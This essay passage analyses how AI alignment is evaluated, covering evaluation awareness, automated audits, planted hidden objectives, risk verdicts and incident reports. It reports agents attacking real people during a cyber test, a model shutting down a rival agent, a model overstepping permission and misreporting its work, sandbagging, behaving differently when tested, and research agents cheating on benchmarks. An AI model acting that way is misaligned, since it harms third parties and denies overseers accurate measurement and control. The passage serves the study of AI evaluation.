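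A specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, makes part of this gradable. Two graders who have the manager's request will almost always agree on whether a letter calls the employee punctual. They will agree less often on whether calling him "reliable" breaks a rule against false statements, and less still if the rule forbids "misleading" statements instead. A specification can also set which rule takes priority when two conflict, but nobody can foresee every conflict.

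### From good behaviour to a good disposition

Now suppose that everyone accepts the specification and a model has followed it in every test. The argument that this is weaker evidence of alignment than correct answers are of ability has four premises:

1. Alignment is a claim about a disposition, which is what a model would do across a range of situations, including those never tested.
2. Tests only sample behaviour.
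3. Untested situations may differ from tested ones in ways that matter.
4. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Abilities, like honesty, are dispositions. When we say that a model can do arithmetic, we mean that it would also solve problems we haven't given it, and showing by sampling that it is *reliably* good at arithmetic is about as hard as showing that it is reliably honest. But many important claims about ability are only about what a model *can* do, and one success is usually enough to establish those. If a model finds one serious security hole in a program nobody has examined before, it can find such holes, unless it cheated or was extremely lucky. If it reports the hole instead of exploiting it, we have learned what it did once, but not whether it would reliably do the same.

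The position is reversed when the result is bad.

| Claim | One good result | One bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Close to proof | Weak evidence against |
| The model would never do this kind of harm | Weak evidence for | Disproof |

Testing can show that a model is misaligned in some respect much more easily than it can show that a model is aligned. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might bring it out.

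The second premise leaves out other kinds of evidence. Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, as well as the data and rewards used to train it. If training consistently rewarded admitting mistakes, that is some reason to expect honesty in situations nobody tested. However, researchers usually have to compare an internal pattern with the model's behaviour to find out whether it corresponds to deception. Evidence from inside the model is therefore useful but not fully independent of the tests.

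As for the third premise, scientists in every field draw conclusions about cases they haven't observed. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs to patients who weren't in the trial. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 0.3%, provided the runs are a random sample of the situations it will meet. But test authors choose the situations, and they can't safely test a model by giving it real control of a power station. If 2% of a model's real tasks are of a kind that no test covers, it could violate the specification in all of them. Even if the 0.3% limit holds for the other tasks, the upper limit on the overall rate is then about 2.3%.

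Whether this matters depends on the harm. If the violations are rude replies, the developer can count them after release and correct the model, but that approach is inadequate for a violation that nobody can reverse.

Alignment and ability differ most on the fourth premise. If a model answers that 347 plus 586 is 933, it is correct whether or not anyone is watching. But a model may ask permission before deleting files because it generally respects its instructions or because it has noticed that it is being tested, and the transcript is the same in both cases.

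A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, just as an honest accountant who spots the auditor carries on as before. A model that always suspects a test might always behave well, but its good behaviour would depend on that suspicion and end if something convinced it that a situation was real. Experiments are needed to find out how often models recognise tests and how this affects their behaviour.

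### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). During an experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what they had done.

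A rise like this can make a model look better without any improvement. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%.

If its successor has the same dispositions but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 1.8%. That is a fall of more than half, even though the rate in real use hasn't changed.

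Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This can mislead them because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or write "this looks like a test" without acting on it. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card (the developer's account of how it tested the model) for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, evaluation awareness was about 30% higher than for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase came more from how the model phrased its refusals than from any change in its reasoning.

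A more direct approach is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that doing this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in audits of that model. If the suppression worked, most of the model's good behaviour didn't depend on noticing the test. But the suppression may have left some awareness in place, or changed the behaviour by disturbing something else in the model.

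Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic considers its measurements of awareness imperfect. Anthropic also warns that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluation awareness can therefore also make capability tests unreliable when a low score is the reassuring result.

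Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. If Claude believed the instructions, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it treats targets it knows to be real. Still, the incidents show that a model can cause real harm while it may think it is taking a test.

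Researchers could learn more by repeating such a task in a sealed copy of the internet and varying only what the model reads about its surroundings. If the attacks stopped when the instructions described the targets as real, the false description would probably explain much of the original behaviour. The experiment would not be valid if the model detected that it was in a copy.

### One model audits another

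Checking thousands of situations by hand would take too long, so developers use automated audits. With Petri, a tool Anthropic published in 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model then talks to the model being tested over several turns, playing the user and making up the results of any tools that model uses. An AI judge reads the whole conversation and scores it for qualities such as deception.

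Anthropic relies heavily on its own automated behavioural audit. For Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne, the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or about two sessions per scenario. If a model fails in 1% of runs of one scenario and never in the others, the audit will miss the failure about 98% of the time. If it fails in 1% of runs of every scenario, the audit should produce about 23 failures. Such an audit is therefore much more likely to find widespread faults than faults that appear only in rare circumstances.

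The judge can err in all the ways AI judges do elsewhere, and here it often comes from the same company as the target. Anthropic tested for favouritism by telling Claude judges that Claude had written a transcript. *Section 4b*, by hugobowne, reports that this raised the scores given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The test rules out much favouritism towards the label in the two newer models. A judge could still share the target's idea of what counts as honest, and detecting that would require comparing its grades with those of human graders.

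Auditors can get much closer to ground truth by planting a flaw in a model themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find the flaw. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

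Planted flaws let us put numbers on an audit. Suppose auditors examine 20 models with planted flaws and 20 without. They report a flaw in 15 of the first group and, wrongly, in three of the second, so they miss 25% of flaws and correctly clear 85% of sound models. If they thought beforehand that a new model had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, a clean audit lowers that chance to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 3%.

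This assumes that accidental flaws are as easy to find as ones that researchers planted. If the audit catches a quarter of accidental flaws, the chance falls only to about 9%. Nobody can check that assumption directly, because the accidental flaws that matter most here are the ones nobody has found. Auditors could at least plant many kinds of flaws and see how much the detection rate varies.

### What evaluators can count

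Some misbehaviour is specific enough for evaluators to count. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes some of them. Agents sent real people malicious files, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. They didn't break out of its sandbox, the closed environment for such tests. In the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI says the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real harm.

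Models took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that is an average over seven models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. If AISI divided the runs equally, Mythos 5 had about 17 and took unsanctioned action in more than half of them. The rate for a given model therefore depends on how AISI divided up the runs. These rates also come from a difficult hacking task without filters, so we can't assume similar rates when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

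Counting also requires a rule for what to include. AISI could use the test's intended scope, much like a specification. It is fairly easy to decide whether an action fell outside that scope, but not why the model took it. AISI is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such actions "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

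Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company later retreated from this view. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals could both have played a part. The misconfiguration explains why the attacks reached real systems, but not why the models kept going if there were signs that the systems were real.

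A count of incidents is also only as complete as the search for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

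Finding the known incidents again tests the search against known answers, but there are only four. The search found all of them. A search that catches half of such incidents would do that about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner, however, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

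### What a verdict of "low" rests on

Developers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so they summarize the risk in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons.

The Risk Report supports the verdict with a chain of claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that is "pervasive" rather than limited to certain contexts. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also makes claims about misalignment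 that appears only in certain contexts and misalignment that someone creates on purpose.

Words like "very unlikely" are consistent with a wide range of risks. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and safeguards would fail to stop 40% of attempts to cause a catastrophe. If every such model made an attempt, the chance of catastrophe from this source would be 0.8%. With 5% and 50%, which fit the words about as well, the chance would be 2.5%, about three times as high.

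Anthropic gives four grounds for its crucial claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Four grounds are better than one, but these aren't independent, because the experience with earlier models comes partly from the same kinds of behavioural test as the new assessment. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, both grounds are weaker, just as a false assumption would weaken all the experiments that share it in Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

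The verdict on the same model has also changed. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the verdict in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. By August, its verdict on Mythos 5 was "low". In the system card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia (2026) also points to deliberately extreme tests, including one in which several agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

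A careful assessor should revise a verdict after new evidence, but the revision means that the earlier "very low" was more confident than the evidence justified, at least by Anthropic's later judgement. The categories are also wide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the risk as "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Measured behaviour can improve without changing the overall verdict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, and that it is much less likely than recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. The verdict still stayed at "low", which is reasonable because the audit can't remove doubts about situations it doesn't include. The detailed results were also mixed. In agentic tests without the extra safeguards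 used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, an outside reviewer, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions at its request. In a post heading, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

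METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This section of the Risk Report concerns whether AI can speed up AI research, which is largely a question of capability. More access and a defined threshold narrowed the disagreement to a specific question but didn't remove it.

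### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

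Among the more gradable parts of alignment are whether a model stays within what the user authorized and whether it reports its work accurately. An evaluator can compare its actions with the authorization, and its account of the work with the log. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence and respect for limits can conflict, because a model that stops to ask whenever it meets an obstacle will finish less work. Someone has to judge how much of one to trade for the other, because no test can determine the right balance.

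Neither Mint nor Rai reports how often the failures occurred or what threshold OpenAI had set. Still, the decision needed less evidence than declaring the model safe would have, because a few clear cases of a model misreporting its work are enough to show that it does so.

Comparisons between models also depend on the test. OpenAI had described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it was better at staying within its authorized scope. In the system card, OpenAI cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. In other simulations, however, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off.

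Both findings can be correct, because a model may respect its limits better in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise. "Better aligned" is then an average that depends, like a capability index, on how much weight each kind of situation gets. A company that uses Astra to maintain its website might reasonably care more about the programming result, while the owner of a system the model might attack would care more about the hacking result.

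The developer chooses the tests, the standard for passing them and the wording of the system card. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who had led the writing of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI in October and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. His resignation is a reason to want outsiders to choose some of the tests, though it doesn't cast doubt on any particular number in the card.

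### Automated researchers and failures with a score

If part of alignment can be scored, AI agents can work on improving the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and hallucination, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores, then tried again.

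The scores came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the original model scores 0.60 and the trained one 0.90, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Fractions of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.38. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

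The researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden to check that the agents weren't just learning the benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also tested with Petri, which had played no part in choosing the methods, and found improvements for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize, so the variety of tests seems to matter a great deal.

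The agents' best methods outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The setup favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 methods, which inflates it by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

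They also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents' code, so it may have missed tricks that another kind of reviewer would notice.

This is good evidence that AI agents can reduce failures that already have decent tests, but weaker evidence about alignment as a whole. A benchmark has to define its failure narrowly. The one for "deception", for example, counts only statements that the model makes under pressure and privately knows to be false, so a model could pass while misleading people with true statements, as the second letter of reference does. In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus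 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Either a little well-chosen training is very effective, or these scores measure only a small part of what the full training does. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the result to overall alignment.

For two larger models, the agents spent a week improving the Petri scores directly. The scores rose for all ten failures together, but Petri was no longer an independent check because it had become the training target.

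Chen and colleagues chose these failures because success in fixing them is measurable. They contrast these failures with problems such as scalable oversight, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success depends much more on human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways in which automated research on such problems could fail. The AI might sabotage the work. The research might find no solution, though people would at least know that. Or the work and the safety assessment built on it might look convincing but contain serious unnoticed errors, so people would wrongly believe that the next model was aligned.

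The hidden benchmark protected Chen and colleagues against this third outcome, but no such benchmark exists for a failure that nobody can score. Researchers could estimate how much they depend on the benchmark by treating one of the ten failures as unscorable at first. The agents would work on it without benchmarks, and reviewers would judge from the written reports whether the method had succeeded before anyone ran the tests. If reviewers often approved methods that turned out not to work, we would have good reason to distrust their approval where no test exists. If they rarely did, that would be encouraging, but reviewers may well make more mistakes on the failures that nobody can score.
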